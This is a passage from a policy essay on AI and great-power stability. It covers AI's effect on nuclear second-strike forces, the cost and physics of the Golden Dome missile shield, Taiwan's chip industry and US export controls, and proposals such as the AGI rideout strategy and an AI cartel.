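Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. According to Fearon, Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that the attacker's task may be computationally intractable, meaning that no possible computer could do it in a useful amount of time. The attacker must merge reports from many kinds of sensor into one accurate picture. Each decoy or false signal adds combinations to consider, and the defender can keep adding decoys and signals. Geist also expects AI to be good at deception. It might generate convincing false movements for decoys or work out what an enemy's software will misidentify as a missile truck. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

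The argument about deception seems stronger than the argument about computation. A problem can be intractable in general and still have approximate solutions that work well in most real cases, as with planning delivery routes. An approximate solution is little use to an attacker who must find every submarine, but it might be enough for one who would accept finding most of them. Winter-Levy is also not sure he would go as far as Geist. The argument about deception does not depend on any theorem, and the defender only needs to keep the attacker in doubt. However, a country much weaker in AI might build decoys that fool its own analysts but not its rival's.

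### Command systems and partial success

AI could probably do more damage through hacking. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some already have weaknesses. Fearon proposes keeping the vital parts off outside networks and protecting messages that must go by radio with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit.

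Cutting a government off from its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry handwritten orders from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. The damage from a cyberattack would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before engineers repaired it. If the other side noticed an intruder in its command system, it might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

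Most academics think a first strike that only partly succeeded would be worthless, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could devastate the United States. American governments have nonetheless long followed a policy of damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, found it plausible that a leader who could cut a retaliation from 300 weapons to five would weigh the decision to strike very differently. If so, AI could gradually weaken deterrence even if it never made a splendid first strike possible.

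### Golden Dome

People outside governments can examine missile defense more closely than any other part of this contest. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, would combine interceptors on land and at sea with thousands in orbit that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. At that stage a missile is bright, easy to track, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

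The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system like the one in the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Trump had put the cost at $175 billion and said he expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has estimated $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimators misunderstand the design, which the Pentagon has largely kept secret.

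More than 60 percent of CBO's total pays for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* explains that they could engage only ten missiles at once. With two shots at each missile, 20 interceptors would be in the right place while the other 7,780 were elsewhere over the Earth. The interceptors would also fall out of orbit after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000.

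Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, use a simple model to work out how many interceptors different threats would require. An interceptor that flies at speed v can reach a missile if it is close enough when the launch happens. Its reach is

r = v(t_b − t_r) + a,

where t_b is how long the missile's engine burns, t_r is the delay before the interceptor sets off, and a is the radius of the launch area. The share of the Earth's surface within that reach is r²/4R², where R is the Earth's radius. If the satellites need to cover latitudes only up to L, stopping n missiles launched together takes

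N = n × 4R² sin L / r²

interceptors, with one shot at each missile.

China's densest field of missile silos, at Hami, has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometers. Lair and colleagues assume that its missiles burn for 190 seconds. Interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers a second and set off after 30 seconds can reach 665 kilometers, and the formula gives a total of 27,319 interceptors. The first three rows of the table are Lair and colleagues' results, and the last two apply the same formula to possible Chinese responses.

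| Case | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|
| 110 missiles, 190-second burn, 30-second delay | 27,319 |
| Delay cut to 15 seconds | 22,985 |
| Interceptors fly at 6 km a second, not 4 | 12,452 |
| China doubles the missiles in the field | about 54,600 |
| Missiles burn for only 100 seconds | about 130,000 |

AI could shorten the delay by recognizing a launch sooner and choosing a target automatically. This would reduce the number of interceptors needed by only about a sixth, and Lair and colleagues warn that a 15-second delay would leave people practically no time to decide, so the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. Faster interceptors would reduce the number of satellites needed by much more, but they have to be much heavier, so the total cost hardly falls. China could undo all these gains by building missiles that burn out in 100 seconds, though such missiles would carry less.

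Russia's liquid-fueled Sarmat missiles are easier targets, partly because they burn longer. Stopping the 34 planned for one base would take 2,646 interceptors on the same assumptions about speed and delay. That figure also allows the interceptors another 100 seconds after the engine stops, by which time some warheads might already have been released.

### Whether a richer country could buy the shield

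A country whose economy had grown eightfold could easily afford Golden Dome, so *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) may rely on a financial obstacle that AI could remove. The important comparison would then be between the cost of adding interceptors and the cost of adding missiles. In the first row of the table, each extra missile at Hami requires about 248 more interceptors. Lair and colleagues estimate that each interceptor costs about $4.3 million to build and launch, using a price for the interceptor itself that they describe as unrealistically low. Each extra missile would therefore force the defender to spend about $1.1 billion, or about $5.5 billion at CBO's average of $22 million per interceptor.

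If the defender's economy were eight times as large as China's and each side spent the same share of output on this contest, China could keep up as long as each extra missile and silo cost less than about $130 million, or $680 million at CBO's price. China could probably stay under the lower limit and almost certainly under the higher one. If the defender's economy were a hundred times as large, the limits would fall to about $11 million and $55 million, and building more missiles might no longer be enough. Economic dominance could therefore eventually threaten this part of a rival's deterrent, but only if it were extreme. The weaker state would also have cheaper options than matching interceptors with missiles.

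Money would not solve every technical problem either. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades. Lamb and Grego write that none of its systems has yet proven able to stop a single long-range missile under real attack conditions, and they see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data on the enemy's decoys. Winter-Levy points out that an enemy can hide its decoys or test misleading ones.

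Even one surviving Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to Lamb and Grego. The orbital interceptors in CBO's design could not engage that many missiles at once, although other parts of the system might stop some of the warheads.

By late 2026 the Pentagon's immediate aims were much narrower than those in the original order. Guetlein said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a smaller nuclear state. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that 12 companies passed ground tests for orbital interceptors over the summer, and that flight tests will begin in 2027. Congress seemed unlikely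 to approve an extra $18 billion Trump had requested for the next year. The program had committed 90 percent of its funding by August, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026).

A modest shield could still worry Russia and China, because it might work better after an American first strike than before one. If such a strike left a country with only 15 missiles, a shield that could stop ten could block most of its retaliation. Lamb and Grego mention that a limited Russian or Chinese strike, meant to coerce the United States, might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. If a shield could stop strikes of that size, the weaker side would have to threaten a much larger one, which its opponent might find harder to believe.

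### Russian and Chinese responses

In a joint statement in May 2025, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping called the program deeply destabilizing and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month, China's foreign ministry said the program would turn space into a battlefield and urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the shield a matter for the United States to decide but saying it would make new talks on nuclear arms necessary. Both governments would complain about a shield whether or not they expected it to work, so their weapons programs are better evidence of what they fear.

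Russia has been preparing for better American defenses for a long time. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defenses. Fearon thinks this contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal city. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop it. Russia might also be able to leave such torpedoes on the seabed. The Sarmat missile, which had its second successful test in May 2026 after several failures, may have the range to reach the United States over the South Pole, where American radars and interceptors are sparse.

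Fearon lists other options, most of which do not require the best AI. A state could use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or put warheads into a partial orbit and bring them down from an unexpected direction. It could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along the same routes as illegal drugs. If AI ever made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States could hide missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could hide them in Lake Baikal.

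But some of these responses take a long time. Putin announced a test of Poseidon's nuclear power unit in October 2025, 23 years after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia had time because its existing missiles could already overwhelm American defenses. A state facing a rival whose economy doubled every year would have to rely on quicker measures, such as decoys and netting.

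The quicker measures are also dangerous. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, which makes accidents more likely, and giving junior officers the authority to launch in case an enemy cuts off their superiors. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would be worse, because its discovery could start a war and its owner would have little control over who found it. A weaker state could therefore restore its deterrent and still leave both countries less safe than before. Fearon concedes that such arms racing would be costly and risky. This risk is the most serious qualification to his argument, because it makes war more likely even if AI never defeats a second strike.

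### When leaders fear the wrong thing

Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that competition over AI can cause a war only if AI gives some government a reason to use force and deterrence then fails, so that its leaders decide force is worth the risk. Both conditions depend on what the leaders believe. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a government could feel compelled to strike first if it were convinced that a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

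If the belief were false, an all-out attack would still be suicidal, because the rival's missiles would still work. The belief is more likely to make a government accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the government rates the harm of nuclear war at 100 and of total subjugation at 10. If it were certain of being subjugated, it would accept up to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war to prevent that. If it saw a one in five chance of subjugation, it would still accept a risk of up to 2 percent. At that level of risk, it might sabotage the rival's data centers or put its own missiles on hair-trigger alert.

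Mueller thinks that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the damage they would do is so obvious. He worries more about limited attacks, especially ones the attacker hopes to deny. The United States would probably not answer a damaged data center with nuclear weapons, and everybody knows this. Each side might then retaliate in small steps until the dispute became a crisis in which both feared a first strike. Fearon, who considers a premeditated nuclear attack unlikely, also sees most of the danger in this kind of crisis.

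Mueller advises the country that is ahead to avoid overselling what AI can do for its armed forces. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that the military advantages would be uncertain and easy to overstate. The US government has done nearly the opposite of what Mueller advises by promising a shield against every missile and writing about global dominance in AI. A Russian general planning for 2035 cannot assume the shield will fail, even though American engineers may find the promise absurd. Companies that need investors also have a strong incentive to oversell, and a government has little power to stop them.

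Sarah Kreps sees the uncertain years before AGI as the main danger. She compares them with the early nuclear age, when states knew little about one another's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She therefore thinks a faster race could be safer, provided governments can see roughly how far along their rivals are. AGI might then simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or a threat, so that leaders blunder into fewer crises.

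Kreps's proposal depends heavily on that condition. She admits that a government that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Some of the most worrying advances would also be easy to hide. Winter-Levy observes that a rival could see new interceptors or large numbers of ocean sensors, but might never learn that the United States had become much better at analyzing its existing satellite images.

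Nuclear deterrence also benefits when a government is unsure whether it has found all its rival's submarines, because it will then hesitate to attack. More accurate knowledge could remove that reason for caution. But it is dangerous for a government to be unsure whether its own submarines are safe. Greater openness about AI would reduce this danger only if it did not also reveal where the submarines were.

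A faster race would also give the weaker side less time to protect its weapons. Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether AI advances faster than states can adapt their nuclear forces. If it does, a deterrent could be vulnerable for a time, or its owner could believe it was. Kreps favors shortening the uncertain years before AGI, but a country that needs five years to disperse its missiles and build decoys is safer if AI takes ten years to threaten the missiles than if it takes two.

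## Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

The United States and China are more likely to fight over Taiwan than over anywhere else, and nuclear weapons are less effective at preventing a fight over a disputed island than at protecting a country's own cities. Taiwan also makes most of the chips that advanced AI runs on. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and analysts commonly put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI processors and rely on TSMC to make them.

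Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. Because it sold no designs of its own, rival firms could all trust it with their work, and their large orders helped it find the causes of defects sooner than its competitors. New factories became so expensive that most competitors stopped trying to keep up. The American company GlobalFoundries gave up on the most advanced processes in 2018, and Intel fell behind. Other countries still control essential inputs, such as chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory chips from South Korea. But TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, so even a processor made in America may have to go to Taiwan before anyone can use it.

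### Domestic factories and export controls

Hendrycks and colleagues write that many analysts see a "double-digit probability" of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade. They expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the United States committed in its entire 2022 CHIPS Act. They want governments to subsidize advanced fabs at home, which would provide insurance against a war and also make the country richer by giving it more chips to run AI on.

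The strategy would use export controls to track advanced chips. Sellers would need a license that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they were supposed to be. The stated targets are terrorists and small pariah states, but the strategy's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China, and actual American controls are aimed mainly at China. The policy is listed under nonproliferation, but it also helps determine which superpower becomes richer and better armed.

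### What Arizona can make

TSMC's American factories are in Phoenix. The table combines a July timetable from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) with later news from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). A smaller number of nanometers (nm) means a more advanced process.

| Fab | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | volume production since late 2024 |
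| Second | 3 nm | equipment due in late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm or newer | equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | construction began on December 4, 2026; no production date |

The first fab turns out about as many working chips per wafer as TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Its technology is still well behind theirs. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before it will start making them in Arizona. If the third fab takes as long as the second to go from equipment to production, it will open around mid-2028.

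TSMC first promised to spend $12 billion in Arizona. By July 2026 the promise had grown to $265 billion and 12 facilities. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the Department of Commerce credits the increase to a January trade deal with Taiwan. At the December groundbreaking, Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC said it was still $265 billion, as Faisal (2026) reports in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*.

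Once TSMC finishes all its announced fabs, about 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips will be in Arizona. American data centers hold roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. If American buyers normally took three-quarters of TSMC's newest chips and could then get only those made in Arizona, they would receive about 40 percent of their usual supply.

TSMC's Arizona fab could make more AI chips if it made fewer phone processors. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) puts Apple's share of the output at 100 million chips a year. A phone processor takes up about 100 square millimeters of silicon and a large AI chip about 800, so the same silicon could make about 12 million large AI chips, minus those lost to defects, which ruin a greater share of large chips. Packaging might be the harder problem. TSMC plans packaging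 plants in Arizona, but through 2025 it sent the AI processors it made there to Taiwan for this step.

### What China can buy and make

American export policy loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule ended the bureau's presumption that it would refuse to license chips for China like Nvidia's H200, which is fast but a generation old. Sellers could ship China at most half as many of each product as they had shipped to American customers, and had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order. One aim was to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

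In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed licenses wherever they operated. A rule that took effect on November 19 covers companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the hundred thousand that some data centers hold. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling.

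By then the licensed trade had stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter and left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast. At about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips.

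The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. It uses older ones and exposes each layer of a chip several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the advanced machine. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

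If Chinese companies had plenty of good chips at home, they would have less need to rent American ones in Malaysia, and Washington would have had less reason to write the November rule. Still, Chinese models are only about three months behind the best American ones on public benchmarks. The chip shortage seems to have less effect on the quality of China's best models than on how much AI the country can run.

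### Who would lose from a war

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 how much a conflict over Taiwan would reduce output in its first year:

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

These figures predate most of the AI boom, so American losses would probably be larger now. Even so, China would lose more than the United States. Japan, South Korea and Europe would suffer too, which gives all of them a reason to discourage an attack.

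China could not expect to capture a working chip industry. TSMC's fabs need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. But China could stop the fabs with a blockade. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), a CSIS report on 26 blockade wargames, found that Taiwan's natural gas would run out in about ten days if no ships got through. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, which the fabs need to run.

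Stopping the fabs would also sabotage American AI on a scale China could hardly achieve any other way. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubted that either power could hit enough AI-related targets in the other's homeland, but TSMC's most advanced fabs are outside American territory, in a few clusters within about 300 kilometers of the Chinese coast. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists chip foundries as possible targets of a preventive attack. He adds that in a war over Taiwan, either power might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had not caused the war.

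The damage would take time to change who led in AI, because American data centers would keep the chips they already had. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and normally adds 5 a year, all from Taiwan. China has 2 units and will make 1 more at home in the coming year. If a war closed Taiwan's fabs and Chinese production doubled every year, China would overtake the United States in the fourth year. If American fabs could supply 40 percent of the usual 5 units, China would overtake it in the fifth year. But if Chinese production stayed at 1 unit a year, China would need eight years to draw level if the United States had no fabs, and would never catch up if American fabs supplied that 40 percent. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that losing Taiwan could make China dominant in AI thus depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows, and a war would cut China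 off from many of the foreign parts it needs to expand production.

### Whether the United States would still defend Taiwan

Taiwanese writers call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because the world's dependence on it gives other countries a reason to protect the island. Moving production to Arizona would make a war less damaging for the United States, but it might also give Americans less reason to prevent one. American help may decide the outcome of such a war. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), another CSIS report by the same three researchers, describes 24 runs of a war game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan fought alone.

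Dependence on Taiwan's chips may protect the island less than the term "silicon shield" suggests. A war would probably close the fabs whoever won, so the United States has a strong reason to prevent a war but much less reason to fight once one has started. A president who cared only about chips might press Taiwan to make concessions. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, argued in September 2025 that the United States would be better able to defend Taiwan if it made half the chips it needs, since it could not easily fight a war while its supply came from the battlefield. He was also trying to win factories for America, but the argument is reasonable, because a country with its own chips has less to lose by refusing to make concessions.

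American interest in Taiwan is also older than the island's chip industry. In 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, although TSMC did not yet lead the world in advanced chips. China's claim to Taiwan is older still, so chips did not create the dispute. They change how much each side would lose in a war, but they are unlikely to settle the dispute.

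American export controls have a similar effect on China. Since November 2024 TSMC has refused to make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, and the November 2026 rule gives fabs fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not a restricted one. These controls are steadily reducing what Chinese AI companies would lose if Taiwan's fabs closed. The rest of the Chinese economy still depends on Taiwanese electronics and foreign trade, so China's total losses from a war would be enormous.

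### AI-improved targeting in the first days

AI could also make an attack on Taiwan more likely to succeed. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes a scenario in which China is the first to use AI to make its missile targeting faster and more accurate. Early in an attack on Taiwan, it destroys much of the American force in the western Pacific. This would probably not threaten America's nuclear deterrent, but it could leave the United States with little besides nuclear threats until reinforcements arrived from far away.

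He notes that American forces there are already dangerously exposed to Chinese missiles. About nine-tenths of the aircraft that the United States and Japan lost in the CSIS invasion games were destroyed on the ground by missiles. China can find runways without AI, so better targeting would matter more against targets that move, such as ships, mobile launchers and aircraft scattered to small airfields. A carrier at full speed travels about 14 kilometers in the fifteen minutes a missile might take to arrive, so the attacker has to track it throughout the missile's flight. AI could sort the satellite, radar and radio data needed for this much faster than people can.

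Fearon's remedy is to make conventional missiles harder to find, and some of this needs little technology. If a commander privately flips a coin to choose a launcher's next hiding place, no AI can predict the choice, though AI might still find the launcher once it gets there. The remedy also takes time, and Fearon thinks delay could matter here because a defender needs to rebuild its forces or adopt the same AI before an attacker exploits its lead.

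Better targeting would help Taiwan too. The strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so landing ships moving at 30 kilometers an hour would be exposed for more than four hours. If both sides could find and hit almost anything that moved, an invasion force would suffer very heavy losses, provided that the defenders' missiles survived the first hours. That condition makes a crisis dangerous, because China would have a strong reason to fire before the missiles dispersed, and the United States would have a reason to disperse them early, which might look like preparation for war.

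### The case that chip competition calms relations

A government that expects its position to improve has little reason to fight now. The military balance around Taiwan has moved in China's favor for three decades, and Chinese chips are improving. Mueller suggests that China might be content as a "fast follower", letting Americans pay for the breakthroughs, copying them, and using them more effectively. In that case, attacking American AI would destroy what China hoped to copy. China would still need chips to run what it copied, but older ones would be good enough for much of the work in factories and offices.

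Building fabs is also a slow and visible way to compete. A government can count a rival's fabs in satellite pictures years before they produce anything, and it can respond by building its own, which doesn't threaten anyone's cities. As each country makes more of its own chips, it becomes harder for either to hurt the other by cutting off supplies. Licensed sales could help in the meantime. Under the January rule, China gained some computing power whenever American companies bought more of the same chips, much like the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy.

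The cost of a war supports all of this. A 17 percent fall in China's output would be far worse than anything the country has suffered since the famine around 1960, and even a severe chip shortage would shrink its economy far less.

### The case that it inflames them

Beijing's incentives change if it expects AI to reverse the military trend. If Chinese leaders came to believe that by 2032 American factories and drone forces, run on many times more chips than China had, would make an invasion hopeless, they would see the next few years as their best chance. China would then be in the position of the declining state in Fearon's model, and export controls would be partly responsible for the decline.

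American AI will depend almost entirely on Taiwan until at least 2028, and less each year after that as newer fabs open in Arizona. China could therefore do the most damage to American AI by closing Taiwan's fabs before the newer Arizona fabs open. American intelligence officials say Xi Jinping has told his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. China may then be able to attack while American dependence is still near its peak, although the order does not mean that Xi has decided to attack.

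The two governments also cannot easily feel secure at the same time. Beijing can relax if Chinese chips improve quickly, but Washington may then conclude that its controls have failed and tighten them. Controls that work would reassure Washington but give Beijing more to fear. On Copeland's theory of trade expectations, the frequent policy changes are themselves dangerous. A Chinese planner who saw Washington allow sales in January and write new restrictions in November could not count on American chips in 2028, whatever the current rules allowed.

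### Facts that would decide between them

For now, the more reassuring argument seems stronger. Chinese leaders would risk much of their economy, and perhaps their hold on power, by starting a conflict over an AI disadvantage that is not yet visible in their factories or armed forces. China is also better placed than Japan was when it lost American oil in 1941, because it can make its own chips, though worse ones.

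Whether waiting is a good strategy for Beijing probably depends most on how fast China's own production of AI chips grows, including the memory they need. If production doubles every year, waiting is a good strategy. If it stalls at a few hundred thousand chips a year while American data centers keep growing, waiting looks much worse.

It also matters who ended Nvidia's licensed sales. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip that Washington allowed. If Beijing did the same with these chips, its leaders presumably think Chinese companies can manage without them. If American conditions ended the sales, they have more reason to feel the United States is trying to hold China back.

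On the American side, the date when Arizona can both make and package AI chips matters more than the total TSMC promises to invest, because until then a blockade could halt most new American AI hardware. The number of American and Taiwanese missiles that would survive a surprise attack matters even more, because a Chinese government that expected an invasion to fail would have little reason to try one, even if it thought it was losing the competition over chips.

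## Proposals for keeping peace between unequal AI powers

Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop building AI, so one of them will probably have to live with the other's lead. Governments have negotiated terms for unequal power before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. In return, the United States agreed not to add fortifications on most of its islands in the western Pacific, which made its larger fleet harder to use near Japan. The signatories also stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years.

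The treaty therefore limited how large the American lead could be, how fast it could grow and how the United States could use it. Each navy could check on the others because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The United States had a good reason to comply, since Congress did not want to pay for more ships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, so the peace it brought was temporary. A proposal for AI has to do the same three things: limit how large a lead is, how fast it grows or how it is used, let the rival verify those limits, and give the leader a reason to comply.

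### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the race turns out, rather than on trying to win it or slow it down. They see danger in a contest where both governments believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy has two main parts: making the US AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little, and preparing to counter the AI-enabled weapons that rivals might build.

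An anonymous blog's review of the strategy, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), lists more practical steps. The government would harden data centers, spread them out and protect important staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up work on countermeasures. The review also summarizes the case against racing, which is that a race benefits the United States only if it gets to AGI first, gains from it quickly, keeps the advantage, avoids a preventive attack and copes with the disruption at home. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would happen about a third of the time.

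According to the same review, Frelinger and Mueller reject large attacks on AI facilities because the attacks could set off a catastrophic war. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains more fully that a country that attacks its rival's military AI will look as if it is preparing for war, and must be ready for the consequences if a secret attack is discovered. Threats of retaliation have a different weakness, because they deter only an enemy who believes them and expects the victim to identify the attacker. Defenses avoid both problems because they are in place before an attack, whoever carries it out, and mostly add little offensive power that a rival could fear.

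A country has to pay for most defenses in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever weak point remains. Mueller adds that defenses deter poorly when attacking is cheap. If a cyberattack costs $1 million and would gain the attacker $1 billion, it is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above one in a thousand, unless the attacker fears retaliation.

Rideout requires nothing of other countries, so the United States could adopt it without a treaty and would have strong reasons to keep to it. But it does not limit how large an American lead becomes, how quickly it grows or how the United States uses it. It might even widen the lead, because *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) finds that modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. As the United States hardened its data centers, China might also conclude that its chance to attack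 was running out. If it expected them to be nearly invulnerable by 2030, it would have more reason to attack them in 2028.

The strategy would do more for peace if the weaker state also adopted it. A country that cannot match its rival's drone fleet may still be able to afford decoys, spare generators and missiles that survive a first strike. These would reduce what the stronger state could gain by attacking, even if the economic gap kept widening.

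An anonymous reviewer objects that Frelinger and Mueller are inconsistent, because they doubt spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI but rely on an intelligence center to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. The objection is weaker when dominance comes from AI short of superintelligence, because a government can hide an algorithm much more easily than a shipyard or a million drones.

### Promises not to attack

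Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which combines resilience with promises. The United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI. The United States would also avoid using new AI-based capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others, and the two countries could work together against terrorists who tried to make biological weapons with AI.

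He thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his account, peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first. He therefore wants countries to preserve many ways of retaliating. For a weaker state, this is probably the most valuable part of his proposal, because it does not depend on the stronger state's goodwill.

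The promise not to attack data centers favors the leader, which has more of them to protect. The follower gives up one of its few ways of slowing the leader down. In exchange, it gets a promise of good behavior that the leader would have to keep when it was stronger. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

Restraint would limit how the leader used its power, and rivals could at least watch what the leader did. But if the balance shifted by 30 percent a year, then before becoming too weak to resist, a rival would see far fewer tests of the leader's intentions than Britain saw of America's around 1900.

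### Making military AI recognizable

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control cannot work for AI. Inspectors would need to see so much code and data that they would learn the inspected country's military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces.

An alternative proposal is to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to make them more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither country had done it to help inspectors.

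An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would deliberately create differences between military and civilian AI. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips, stay off civilian networks and make decisions in a way people could follow. The cartel would audit its members and share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, as American chemical firms did when staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention could have cost them up to $600 million a year.

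A watermark can show that a marked system is military, but an unmarked system may be military too, so a rival would still depend on the audits. Labels could also go out of date quickly. Vaynman and Volpe warn that armed forces could convert some civilian AI to military use in hours instead of months. Their example is a cargo ship with AI navigation that becomes a crewless warship once somebody fits missile launchers. A government alarmed by its rival's civilian factories would feel little safer knowing they were civilian today.

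The cartel could allow limits on particular weapons, as the naval powers agreed for battleships, though it would not limit the size or speed of a lead. For example, rivals might agree to cap the number of attack drones or orbital interceptors. This would restrict what the leader could do with its wealth, but not how rich it became.

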